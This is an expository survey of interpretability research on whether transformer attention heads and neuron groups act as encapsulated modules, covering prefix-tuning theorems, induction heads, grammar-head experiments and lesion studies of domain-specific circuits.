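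The most serious way a prompt can influence a head is through earlier layers, because they can pass it content. An early head could read the instruction "treat every noun as singular" and write "the subject is singular" into the residual stream at "boats", in exactly the direction a later head reads. The later head would then process the altered input as usual, and nothing in its own matrices could prevent this.

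Some heads depend on such messages. Elhage and colleagues found what they call induction heads in small two-layer models. If "Barack Obama" has appeared in a text and "Barack" appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier "Obama" and makes it more likely as the next word. This requires information about which word came before "Obama", which a first-layer head writes into the stream at that position. After correcting a software error, Elhage and colleagues found that two of their induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

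Researchers can look for a direct route between two components by multiplying the earlier one's output matrix by an input matrix of the later one. If the product is zero, that input matrix discards everything the earlier component writes. But a third component between them may still pass the information on. Only first-layer heads avoid this problem, because the stream they read contains just the tokens and, in some models, their positions.

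### Transformers built from programs

One can build a transformer without any of these leaks. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The compiler gives each variable its own subspace of the stream, at right angles to all the others, and reserves that subspace for the variable throughout the network. The compiled models also leave out layer normalisation.

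One program computes, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For "xacx" the answers are 1, ½, ⅓ and ½. The compiled model's stream has 14 dimensions, 12 for the input and one for each of two variables. An MLP layer sets the first variable to 1 wherever the letter is "x" and to 0 elsewhere. An attention head then averages that variable over the positions so far and writes the result into the second. The stream also records whether a letter is "a" or "c", but the head doesn't read those dimensions, so replacing either letter with the other leaves its output exactly the same.

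This proves that components can use a shared stream without sharing information. It doesn't show that training would produce such a clean separation, and Lindner and colleagues expect that nobody will ever compile a full language model this way. Reserving a subspace for every variable also requires many dimensions.

They therefore trained a single matrix to compress the stream into fewer dimensions, keeping all the other weights fixed. The letter-counting model worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. In a version with 8, the variables the program needed mostly had their own dimensions, the unneeded letters had disappeared, and the codes for position overlapped. So training can protect important variables from interference, at least in a tiny model with one task. But even this restricted training did not preserve the structure that the compiler had built. A compressed sorting program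 reached nearly perfect accuracy, but its intermediate results differed from the original program's. It seemed to store each number's target position as a quantity instead of as one of several categories.

### What a prefix does to attention

A prompt gives a head more positions to attend to, and it may also change the vectors at the positions that follow. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) separated these two effects. They studied prefixes, which can be ordinary instructions placed before a text or learned vectors that correspond to no words. A soft prompt puts the learned vectors in the model's input, and prefix-tuning supplies them to the attention heads in every layer.

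If the vectors at the later positions stay the same, so do their scores for one another. The prefix only adds terms to the sum by which the head divides. If the prefix takes a share α of the attention from some position, then for every other position:

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight

Suppose a head at "bridge" gives 60% of its attention to "boats" and 15% to "near". An instruction that attracts half of the attention reduces these to 30% and 7.5%. "Boats" still gets four times as much as "near", and no prefix can change that ratio. The head's output becomes a mixture:

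new output = α × (what the head reads from the prefix) + (1 − α) × old output

So how the head divides its attention among the later words is closed to the instruction, while its output is not.

The result holds only within the layer where the prefix acts, and assumes that the later vectors are fixed. With a text prompt, those vectors are fixed only in the first layer, and only if the prefix doesn't alter the position codes of the words after it. By the second layer, the vector at "boats" may already contain information from the instruction. Petrov and colleagues analysed a simplified model with two attention layers and no MLP layer, normalisation or bypass between them, and found that a prefix in the first layer changes relative attention in the second. It adds terms to each score that depend on the attending position or on the position attended to, but no new term that depends on both.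 This allows less change than retraining would, but a term that favours "bridge" over "boats" is enough to redirect a head.

*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes considerably change the attention patterns of real language models, and that longer prefixes change them more. This contradicts the common summary that prompts cannot change attention, but not the theorem, which allows a prefix to attract any amount of attention and to alter relative attention in later layers.

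#### Selecting a skill without changing it

Petrov and colleagues trained a model with one layer and one head to sort digits in ascending order, and it reached 91% accuracy. Retraining all the weights to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy, but using a learned prefix instead gave 0%. The head had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not reverse that.

A second model, with four heads, had learned four tasks: sorting in either direction, and adding one or two to each digit. When nothing indicated which task to perform, it performed each about equally often. A learned prefix raised accuracy on the intended task to at least 90%. Petrov and colleagues suspect that the attention heads compute all four answers at once and that the prefix causes the MLP layer to select one.

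If so, the prefix overrides the sorting heads without penetrating them. Because the model has only one layer, the theorem guarantees that the prefix left relative attention among the digits unchanged, even though the model's behaviour changed almost completely.

A 40-layer model could also combine two skills it had learned, sorting and adding one, with 93% accuracy. It reached only 1% on a task that required counting how often each digit occurred. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy models, and large language models learn a far wider range of skills that a prompt might combine. The theorem also has little bearing on instructions placed after a text, which can draw on the text before them.

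#### Prefixes that can compute anything

A few months later, *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) reached a conclusion that sounds like the opposite. According to the published abstract, prefix-tuning a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function, and a transformer whose depth grows in proportion to input length can approximate any sequence-to-sequence function.

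The two results fit together because a long prefix can serve as a lookup table. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, show this with a one-layer attention network whose weights are random and untrained. Their prompt makes the network imitate a classical statistical method that estimates a function at *x* from stored examples:

estimate = the sum of *K*(*x*, *zⱼ*) × *yⱼ* ÷ the sum of *K*(*x*, *zⱼ*)

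Here *zⱼ* is a stored input and *yⱼ* is its answer. *K*, which is unrelated to the key matrix, is larger the closer *x* is to *zⱼ*. Attention computes this kind of weighted average. The prompt contains the answers, so the network can produce almost any output without changing how it compares the words after the prompt.

This universality has limits. Petrov and colleagues had already given a counterexample in their first paper. An MLP layer that contains a matrix of zeros can destroy all information about the input, and no prefix can restore it. Wang and Chauhan (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, constructed datasets that a given single layer cannot memorise, however long the prompt. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* proves that the number of prompt vectors a one-layer model needs to memorise a dataset can grow exponentially. A survey, *On the Universality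 of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), adds that proving a suitable prefix exists does not show that training can find it.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) describes an experiment with a model that had learned to predict tosses of coins whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. When the coins had only two possible biases, soft prompts improved the model's predictions but could not make them optimal.

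These theorems matter less for encapsulation than a reader might expect from their titles. They concern what a whole network can output when given carefully chosen vectors, most of which match no text. They do not show that a written instruction can change how a particular head works in a trained language model.

### Context as a change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning without training* that giving a transformer block some context has the same effect as removing the context and changing the weights of the MLP layer. This seems to threaten the distinction between a component's stored rules and the information that reaches it.

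Take one token. Let *a* be the output of the attention layer there without the context, *a′* the output with it, and *W* the first matrix of the MLP layer. With the context, the MLP layer computes *Wa′*. It would get the same result from *a* if its matrix were *W* + Δ*W*, where

Δ*W* = *W*(*a′* − *a*)*a*ᵀ ÷ ‖*a*‖²

Here *a*ᵀ is *a* written as a row, and ‖*a*‖² is the sum of the squares of its entries. Multiplying Δ*W* by *a* gives *W*(*a′* − *a*), which is the part that was missing. The formula requires only that *a* is not zero. It describes a block without the bypass that carries the stream around each layer. With the bypass, an additional vector also has to change. Dherin and colleagues checked the full version on a ten-layer transformer trained on regression problems, and the two computations agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context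 Learning* (2025) extends the result and leaves models trained on language for later work.

A prompt does not change the MLP layer's weights, as Dherin and colleagues make clear. Its effect can be described as a change in the weights, but so can any change in the input to a matrix, even in a network with random weights. The description therefore doesn't show that the whole layer is open to the context. Similarly, if a kitchen scale shows two kilograms because someone has added a second bag of flour, one could say that there is one bag on a scale with a different spring. That description gives the right reading but doesn't show whether the scale can be tampered with.

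The formula is more useful for measuring how a change of context affects each neuron. Each row of Δ*W* belongs to one neuron, and the row is zero if that neuron does not respond to the difference between *a′* and *a*. An encapsulated neuron would therefore have a row of zeros for every irrelevant change of context, and the theorem is compatible with the existence of such neurons.

The theorem doesn't mean that a prompt can do everything retraining can. Δ*W* has rank one, so all its rows are multiples of a single row. Petrov and colleagues trained rank-one changes to the MLP layers of a four-layer model, which then performed the digit-counting task with 92% accuracy. With a prefix that had the same number of adjustable values, accuracy was 0%. Training can produce any rank-one change, but a context can produce only those that the attention layer's outputs allow. The implicit change also differs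 from token to token, so no single new set of weights reproduces the context's effect exactly.

### Whether the stream loses anything

A component might also fail to use an instruction because the stream no longer contains it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) argues that this almost never happens. It proves that, with probability one, any two different prompts give different vectors at the last position, so in principle the final vector identifies the entire prompt.

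The proof treats the squared distance between the two vectors as a function of the model's weights. If every operation in the model is real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of measure zero. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by describing weights that give the two prompts different vectors, for example by making one head attend to the first token where the prompts differ. Randomly chosen starting weights then have zero probability of being in the measure-zero set, and gradient descent cannot move them into it in a finite number of steps.

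The theorem assumes a limited vocabulary and context length, random starting weights, training step sizes between 0 and 1, and smooth neuron functions such as GELU. It does not cover ReLU, which has a sharp corner, or rounding, which all hardware does to some degree. It would also fail if two tokens had identical starting vectors. But the experiments suggest these gaps matter little. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about five billion pairs of prompts in each of several models and found no pair with the same vector, even in models with heavily rounded weights. They also recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 small without error. They used the vectors at every position in one layer, trying possible tokens one position at a time until the model's vector matched.

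*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers are not strictly invertible, because attention, normalisation and the MLP layers can all map different vectors to the same result. Text prompts can still all map to different results, because they are a finite set of points in a continuous space, and the vectors that share a result may lie elsewhere in that space.

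A vector can preserve information without making it usable. A checksum, a short code that a computer calculates from a file, differs for practically any two files, but nobody can read a file's contents from it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors for the closest pair of prompts were only 0.001 apart after the first layer. A head cannot run the search that Nikolaou and colleagues used. It multiplies the vector by fixed matrices, so anything outside its read subspace affects it only through normalisation.

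The theorem makes perfect encapsulation unlikely. The same kind of argument probably applies to the 64 numbers in a head's query, at least above the first layer, since they too depend smoothly on the weights. If so, almost any change to the earlier text will alter a trained head's query at least slightly. A trained head could then be encapsulated only to a degree, which would have to be measured.

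## Tests on single attention heads

If a trained head can be encapsulated only to a degree, experiments are needed to measure how much. McGee and Blank (2024), in *Evidence Against Syntactic Encapsulation in Large Language Models*, seem to have run the only experiment that explicitly tests transformer components for encapsulation. They studied heads that link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object, and tested whether the meaning of a sentence affects those links.

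### Grammar heads and implausible sentences

McGee and Blank searched the 144 heads in each of two models, BERT-base and GPT-2 small. They used software to label the grammatical relations in a standard collection of English sentences. For each relation, they scored every head on how often one word in the relation attended most to the other, and picked the head with the highest score. A head could score fairly well on some relations by always attending to the word a fixed distance away. The object of a preposition, for example, is often two words after it, as in "on the table". McGee and Blank therefore used a relation only if its best head clearly beat this fixed-distance strategy.

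They then wrote 50 pairs of sentences for each relation. One pair was "The guide showed the visitor a sculpture" and "The guide showed the sculpture a visitor". Both have the same grammar, with the last noun as the direct object, but the second is implausible. It also contains a lure, since a sculpture is something a guide would show. For subjects, they changed "The surfer at the beach rescued a swimmer" to "The beach at the surfer rescued a swimmer".

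An encapsulated head should link the grammatically correct words equally strongly in both versions. In six of the seven cases, attention between those words was significantly lower in the implausible version.

| Model | Relation | Head | Head finds the right word | Fixed distance finds it | *t* for the drop in attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | direct object | 7-9 | 86% | 40% | 3.64 |
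| BERT | subject | 7-1 | 61% | 46% | 5.01 |
| BERT | object of a preposition | 7-10 | 82% | 35% | 8.60 |
| BERT | indirect object | 6-9 | 77% | 46% | −1.37 |
| GPT-2 | direct object | 2-8 | 82% | 41% | 6.35 |
| GPT-2 | subject | 4-3 | 67% | 49% | 3.73 |
| GPT-2 | object of a preposition | 2-0 | 77% | 35% | 2.88 |

Here "7-9" means head 9 in layer 7, counting from zero. The *t* value is the average difference divided by its standard error. In the six positive cases, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance was below 0.6%.

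A *t* value shows how reliable a difference is more than how large it is, but the results for the lures give some idea of the size. Attention to or from the lure rose significantly in four of the seven cases. Implausibility was enough to make the direct-object heads of both models link the verb more strongly, on average, to the lure than to the real object.

Most of the sentences were also grammatically unambiguous by the time the heads processed them, so the heads didn't need meaning to determine the structure. The experiment therefore mostly meets Fodor's condition that a counterexample must not involve a backup process for difficult input.

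The exception was BERT's indirect-object head, 6-9. Its attention did not change significantly for either the correct word (*p* = 0.18) or the lure (*p* = 0.22). BERT's direct-object head, one layer higher, did respond to the same 50 pairs. Head 6-9 may therefore be encapsulated, but a null result from 50 pairs is weak evidence, and McGee and Blank did not test the head with other kinds of information.

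### Where the meaning gets in

McGee and Blank point out that their implausible sentences are also less predictable. A model's training data will have contained "sculpture" as the object of "showed" more often than "visitor", and this difference could explain the result. They suggest adding a sentence that is sensible but surprising, such as "The guide showed the visitor a cyanotype" (an old type of photograph). If the head responds to plausibility, its attention should be about as strong for "cyanotype" as for "sculpture". If it responds to predictability, its attention should drop as it did for "visitor".

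Either result would mean that the head uses something besides grammar, but the difference matters for Fodor's definition. He allowed a language module its own vocabulary, which could arguably include facts about which nouns tend to go with which verbs. The head's own weights might contain a rule of thumb that the object of "showed" is usually a thing, not a person. A head that relied on this rule would still be using only its input and its own stored rules. The experiment can't rule this out, because each pair changes the words whose link it measures.

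It also can't show where in the model meaning has its effect. BERT's heads were in layers 6 and 7, and GPT-2's were in layers 2 and 4, so earlier layers had already combined information from several words. Even the starting vectors for "visitor" and "sculpture" differ in ways that reflect what the words mean. In GPT-2, the causal mask makes the vector at "showed" depend only on the words up to that point, which are the same in both sentences. For the direct-object head, the difference must therefore come from the vector at the last noun or from the other words that compete for that noun's attention.

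A better experiment would keep the sentence fixed and vary its plausibility by changing the earlier context. For example, "The guide showed the sculpture a visitor" could follow either a story about a museum where the statues are alive and humans are the exhibits, or an equally long story about something else. Researchers would first check that the museum story makes "visitor" more likely as the last word, to confirm that the model can use the story. They would then compare the head's scores before the model converts them into attention weights, since a weight can fall just because another word's score has risen. For comparison, they could insert "to" before "a visitor", which changes the grammar so that "visitor" is no longer the direct object.

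If the scores differ between the two stories, patching could show why. Researchers would need to find the directions in the stream that represent grammatical relations, then copy only that part of the vector from one run into the other. If this removes the difference, an earlier component caused it. If not, the head's read subspace probably includes information about plausibility, which would mean the head itself is penetrated.

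Nobody appears to have repeated McGee and Blank's test on a newer model. This is a serious gap, since both their models date from 2018 or 2019 and have little more than 100 million parameters. The closest follow-up, from Blank's laboratory, is *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025), and the heads it identified are also in BERT. The team wrote 1,200 sentences in twelve grammatical structures, such as "The man gave the woman the milk" and "The woman was given the milk by the man". They trained a classifier on a head's attention weights to judge whether two sentences had the same giver and receiver, then tested it on structures it had not seen.

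The classifier was right 79% of the time for the best head, which is in layer 11. In this head, the verb attended more to the giver than to the receiver in most structures, whichever was the grammatical subject. So BERT has heads that follow meaning across changes in grammar as well as heads that mostly follow grammar. But Denning and colleagues deliberately used sentences in which either person could plausibly be the giver, so they did not test whether plausibility affects this head. They leave open how the two kinds of head are related.

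#### Whether the model relies on these heads

McGee and Blank argue that if any grammatical processing in these models is encapsulated, the models' specialised heads are the best place to look for it. That depends on whether the heads do this processing, and later evidence casts doubt on this. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, 2026) studied four heads in GPT-2 small that attend from verbs to their subjects, including 4-3, McGee and Blank's subject head.

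Timkey and Linzen gave the model openings such as "The woman by the window is", which could continue with "amused" or "dusty". They forced all four heads to attend only to "window" from the verb. If the model used these heads to identify the subject, it should have treated the window as the subject and preferred "dusty". They scored its preference from 0, as if the window were the only noun, to 1, as if the woman were. The average score fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still favoured the true subject.

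Timkey and Linzen also redirected random sets of four other heads. On this scale, the subject heads did not have a significantly larger effect than the random sets. A second measure, based on the probabilities of all possible next words, did show a larger effect, but only just. They suggest that information about the subject may also be available elsewhere in the network, or that the heads mattered more earlier in training.

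This weakens the inference from single heads to the model's grammar as a whole. Plausibility could affect head 4-3 while the model identifies subjects by another route that plausibility does not affect. Evidence that a head is encapsulated would be equally inconclusive if the model hardly relied on that head. A head's role may also vary within a single response. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) reports that which heads retrieve information from the context changes as the model writes, and an average over many texts hides this variation.

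### Heads that attend by position

Heads that attend by position alone seem better candidates for encapsulation. A head that always attends to the previous word does not need information about the topic, the grammar or the user's instructions. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) gives a precise definition. Suppose a head at the end of a text scores each earlier position, and we then shuffle the vectors at those positions. The head is positional on that text if every position keeps its score, and symbolic if the scores move with the vectors.

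Urrutia and colleagues prove that if a head's scores depend neither on which vector is at a position nor on where that vector is, the head must give every earlier position the same score. This is because nothing else could make the scores differ.

They tested this on several models, including a version of Google's Gemma 2 with about two billion parameters. The prompt listed 256 people and their favourite colours, and they swapped blocks of the list to see whether each head's attention stayed at the same positions or moved with the content. Heads tended to be positional in early layers and symbolic in late ones. This roughly fits the idea that early layers gather neighbouring words and later layers search for relevant content.

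But a positional head in this sense is not necessarily closed to content. Under the definition, the words a head could attend to are shuffled while the current word stays the same, and the current word can determine which position the head selects. Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, trained a 12-layer model on a task in which a number specifies how many places to look back, so that "4" refers to the fourth item before it. The heads that learned to do this were positional because their attention did not depend on what the earlier items were, but it still depended on the number. In a language model, an instruction that changed the vector at the current word might redirect such a head in the same way.

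A test can also miss the content that affects a head. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) describes a head in Gemma 7B that looks like a previous-token head. The head attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text. Swapping names and colours wouldn't reveal this dependence on apostrophes, because it doesn't add or remove any.

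#### Evidence from the weights

One way to avoid missing such exceptions is to read a head's limits from its weights. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, does so for one kind of information. Many current models represent position by rotating each query and key by angles that depend on where the token is. The score then depends on the two vectors and on the distance between them. Bento splits it into a part that is the same at every distance and a part that the rotation adds, and compares their sizes:

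ρ = the average, over a range of distances Δ, of ‖*P*(Δ)‖² ÷ ‖*G*‖²

*G* is the matrix *Q*ᵀ*K*, which scores two vectors regardless of the distance between their tokens. *P*(Δ) is the change in that matrix when the tokens are Δ positions apart, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

If ρ is zero, distance has no effect on the head's scores for any text, at least at the distances included in the average. No set of test sentences could guarantee this. A high ρ means only that distance can affect the scores strongly. The head may still respond to words, so a high ρ doesn't show that it is closed to content, as a positional head would have to be.

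### Replacing attention with a fixed pattern

Researchers can also prevent a head's attention from depending on the input's content and measure how much the model's performance falls. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) averaged each head's attention weights over many texts and used that average for every input. They tested two sizes each of BERT and two similar models, keeping the models' other weights fixed and training a small classifier on top for each of six tasks. Performance fell by 8% on average when they replaced the attention weights in every head, and barely changed in most cases when they replaced them in half of the heads.

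The averages combine very different results across tasks. One version of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, stayed at 93% accuracy in labelling parts of speech and fell from 91% to 87% in judging the sentiment of film reviews. But its score for judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 0.47 to 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Stronger models also lost more than weaker ones, so the result may not hold for today's much stronger models.

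Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, applied the idea to models that generate text. Halfway through training, they identified the heads whose attention varied least between inputs, replaced their attention weights with fixed patterns, and continued training. Each fixed weight depended only on the positions of the two tokens it connected. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 0.77% in a model with 124 million parameters and by 0.51% in one with a billion. In the smaller model, choosing the heads at random nearly doubled the increase, so some heads depend on content less than others.

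The replaced heads meet a strict standard of encapsulation in one respect, because no instruction can change where they attend. It is less clear whether an instruction could have changed where the original heads attended. Li and colleagues chose them because their attention varied little on 32 ordinary training texts, but an unusual prompt might have changed it much more. The other heads also had half of the training run to compensate for the replacements.

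When a head's attention pattern is fixed, the rule for where it attends is encapsulated, though that rule is little more than a reflex. The head's output still depends on content, because the values it copies depend on the text. The heads that Li and colleagues replaced also tended to spread their attention widely, giving 19% of it to the most recent 64 tokens, compared with 41% for the other heads in the same layers. So a head with a completely fixed pattern may still collect information from the whole text.

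### Induction heads

Induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, come closer to a small inference. Suppose a text contains the random words "lamp otter green" and, some way further on, "lamp" again:

1. A head in an earlier layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about the word there. The stream at "otter" now includes the information that the previous word was "lamp".
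2. At the second "lamp", the induction head computes a query that matches positions whose previous word was "lamp".
3. The key at "otter" fits this query, so "otter" gets most of the attention.
4. The head copies "otter" into the stream at the second "lamp", which makes "otter" more likely as the next word.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. When a token recurs, the head must attend to the token that followed it earlier, and the head's output must make that following token more likely. Random tokens are useful because the model can't predict them from what it learned about English.

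Olsson and colleagues also tested the explanation by changing the architecture. An ordinary one-layer model can't form induction heads because it has no earlier layer to carry out step 1. The researchers let each head blend a position's key with the key of the position before it, which supplies the missing information. With this change, one-layer models showed the sharp improvement in using earlier text that normally requires two layers.

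The rule an induction head follows seems simple. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how induction heads develop in a simplified transformer trained on a minimal task. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional part of the space of possible weights, and found that only three of those dimensions account for an induction head's emergence.

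#### Which of Fodor's marks they have

An induction head does a specialised job, but it isn't domain-specific in the usual sense. It responds to repetition whether the text consists of names, numbers, computer code or random tokens. It also seems to be automatic, since it responds even in random text, where the model has no reason beyond the repetition itself to expect a pattern. This doesn't show whether an instruction can stop it, which studies of models that copy irrelevant words from their prompts address more directly.

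Encapsulation is harder to judge, because an induction head may be closed to the model's stored knowledge but open to the whole context. In the simplest case, the head has a copying rule in its weights, and everything it copies comes from earlier in the text. The rule applies whatever the words are, and literal copying doesn't require knowing what they mean. If a text has said "The capital of France is Lyon", a head that only copies would favour "Lyon" when the phrase recurs, whatever facts about France the model has stored.

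In a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found heads that met their definition of an induction head on random tokens and also did more abstract work. One helped with translation. As the model translated an English sentence into French or German, the head attended to the English word that corresponded to the next word of the translation, even where the word order differed.

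Another head worked on lists in which each line had two words and a label. For example, a month and an animal had the label 0, and a colour and a fruit had the label 3. At the end of a new line, the head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same type. It often did not attend to lines that shared a word with the new one but were of a different type.

So meaning does affect which earlier words these heads select. Olsson and colleagues offer two explanations. The heads may search generally for similar material, with exact copying as a special case. Or they may copy literally when their input represents the words more or less directly, and behave more abstractly when earlier layers supply more abstract descriptions, such as one that an English word shares with its French translation. In the second case, a head could always apply the same matching rule, but to different information.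 McGee and Blank's result leaves the same uncertainty about grammar heads, and patching the output of the earlier layers could help to resolve it here too.

The weights provide firmer evidence about distance. Bento computed ρ for every head in four models with between 135 million and 7 billion parameters, and separately measured how strongly each head behaved like an induction head. Heads with stronger induction behaviour tended to have lower ρ, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.74. In TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, the ten strongest induction heads were all among the 7% of heads with the lowest ρ. Distance can therefore have relatively little effect on where these heads attend, so they can attend to a match far back in the text about as strongly as to a recent one.

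## Lesion and overlap studies of specialised circuits

A single attention head does too little to count as one of Fodor's modules, so larger groups of components are better candidates. In people, the classic evidence for separate mental systems is a double dissociation, in which one injury impairs ability A but not B, and another impairs B but not A. Damage to the language areas of the left hemisphere, for example, can ruin a person's grammar but leave their logic intact. Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, argued from such findings that language models would need a similar division of labour, which engineers could build in or training might produce by itself. There is now good evidence that training produces something similar.

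### Four kinds of task in six models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tested six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. Eight tasks were about language, twenty about formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and short computer programs), nine about the physical world and nine about social life. In people, a different network of brain regions supports each of these domains, although many of the individual tasks have not been checked against brain data.

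Each task consists of pairs of similar prompts with different right answers. In one physical task, a flashlight shines either on charcoal, which absorbs the light, or on a steel blade, which reflects it. The team scored every neuron in the MLP layers by a method called attribution patching:

score = (activity on the original prompt − activity on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how much the model's preference for the original answer would change if the neuron's activity rose slightly. A neuron therefore scores highly only if its activity differs between the two prompts and that difference affects the answer. The score estimates the effect of replacing the neuron's activity with its activity from the other prompt, so the team didn't have to run that experiment separately for more than a million neurons. For each task, the team kept the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and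 2,523 depending on the model.

On average, two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of their combined neurons, compared with 3.0% for two tasks from different domains. When the team sorted the tasks into four groups by overlap alone, the groups largely matched the four domains, with an agreement of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Overlap does not show that a model depends on these neurons, so Han and colleagues also carried out a kind of lesion. They took the top neurons for one task and, while the model ran a second task, set them to the values they would have had on the other version of the second task's prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

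| Domain of the altered neurons | Loss on other tasks in that domain (points) | Loss on tasks in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference was not statistically significant for social reasoning (*p* = 0.074). In a demonstration, the team asked one model how heat affects a rubber band. When they silenced its language neurons, the model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. When they silenced its physical-reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatical sentences but reached wrong conclusions.

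Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, so the neurons might only reflect what the prompts are about. To check this, Han and colleagues repeated the overlap analysis on GPT-2 small, which represents the meanings of words but cannot do most of the tasks. It got 77% of the language pairs right, but only 3% to 9% of the pairs in the other domains. Guessing would give 25% in those domains, and the model scored lower because it tended to prefer the same answer for both versions of a prompt. Its neurons grouped only weakly by domain, and most of this grouping disappeared when the team left out the language tasks. Measures of how similar the prompts were in wording or meaning also recovered the four domains much less well than the neurons in the original analysis did, reaching an agreement of at most 0.39.

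These controls make it likely that the groups reflect what the models compute. But the controls compare prompts, and tasks in a domain often also share a type of answer. The team scored neurons at the last position before the answer, so some of the top neurons may simply promote numbers or words for feelings.

The separation is also a matter of degree. An overlap of 3.0% means two tasks from different domains share about 6% of their top neurons, whereas random sets of that size would share about 0.1%. With the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. The team repeated the lesions with this wider selection in one model, where the losses were 43.0 and 16.6 points respectively.

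The size of the losses also depends on the type of lesion. The main experiment gave neurons misleading values that pushed the model towards the wrong answer. In one model, the team also tried silencing the neurons or setting them to their average activity. Accuracy within a domain then fell by only 1.5 to 8.5 points, though still more than in other domains. So these neurons can change an answer, but the model can often answer correctly without them.

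### Where the separation stops

Some categories of knowledge do not seem to have their own neurons. In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) studied three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They divided text into four categories in two ways, first by academic subject, such as biomedicine or the humanities, and then into English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. For each division, they calculated the share of each neuron's activity that belonged to each category. A neuron equally active in all four would have 25% in each.

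None of the 939,008 neurons had more than 60% of its activity in one subject. In the other division, between 0.65% and 1.14% of each model's neurons had more than 60% of their activity in one category. Armstrong and colleagues then silenced the 2% of neurons most selective for each category and compared the damage with that from silencing random neurons. In the largest model, silencing the Chinese neurons raised the prediction error on Chinese text by 8.58 nats, so the model typically gave the correct next token a probability about 5,000 times lower. The error on English rose by 0.013 nats. Silencing a subject's neurons harmed predictions on that subject at most 2.4 times as much as it harmed predictions on the other subjects on average.

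Although no separate set of neurons handled a question's subject, a simple classifier could identify the subject from the models' activity more than 85% of the time. Information about the subject was therefore available to other components.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that dedicated neurons form only where the training text falls into separate sets of tokens, as Chinese and English do. Han and colleagues' findings count against this, because questions about feelings and questions about falling objects depended on different neurons even though both were in ordinary English. The two studies may still be compatible. Armstrong's team chose neurons by how active they were, and acknowledges that this may miss some that matter. The team also compared topics, not kinds of reasoning, and a model may answer both anatomy and history questions by recalling facts.

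The studies agree that computer code and mathematics rely on some of the same neurons. Han and colleagues found that code and arithmetic tasks shared many neurons. When Armstrong and colleagues silenced the code neurons, accuracy on mathematical word problems fell by 16 to 24 points more than when they silenced random neurons, even though the problems were in English.

#### Modules that single neurons hide

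A network may also have modules that cannot be found by looking at one neuron at a time. Suppose *a* represents a sentence's grammar and *b* its meaning. If one neuron's activity is *a* + *b* and another's is *a* − *b*, silencing either neuron damages both kinds of information. But adding the two activities gives 2*a* and subtracting them gives 2*b*, so a lesion that targets the sum would remove only the grammar.

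Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, look for specialised combinations of neurons by learning a rotation, or a more general linear transformation, of the network's activity space. They tested the method with lesions in recurrent networks, an older design that processes its input step by step. In one type of recurrent network, silencing individual neurons produced a double dissociation score of 0.00 between two tasks, while silencing the learned subspaces produced scores of 0.37 after a rotation and 0.47 after a general linear transformation.

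For language models, the team trained the transformation to place sentences with the same meaning close together in one subspace and sentences with the same grammatical template close together in another. They then scored how much better the grammar subspace was than the meaning subspace at finding sentences with a matching template. In one model, this score was 0.33 when each subspace had to consist of whole neurons and 0.85 after a rotation.

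Saha and colleagues' abstract describes the result for language models as a dissociation under ablation, but their experiments measured only which sentences were close together. They name behavioural tests as a next step. The result therefore shows that grammar and meaning are separable in the representation, but not whether removing one subspace would leave the other ability intact.

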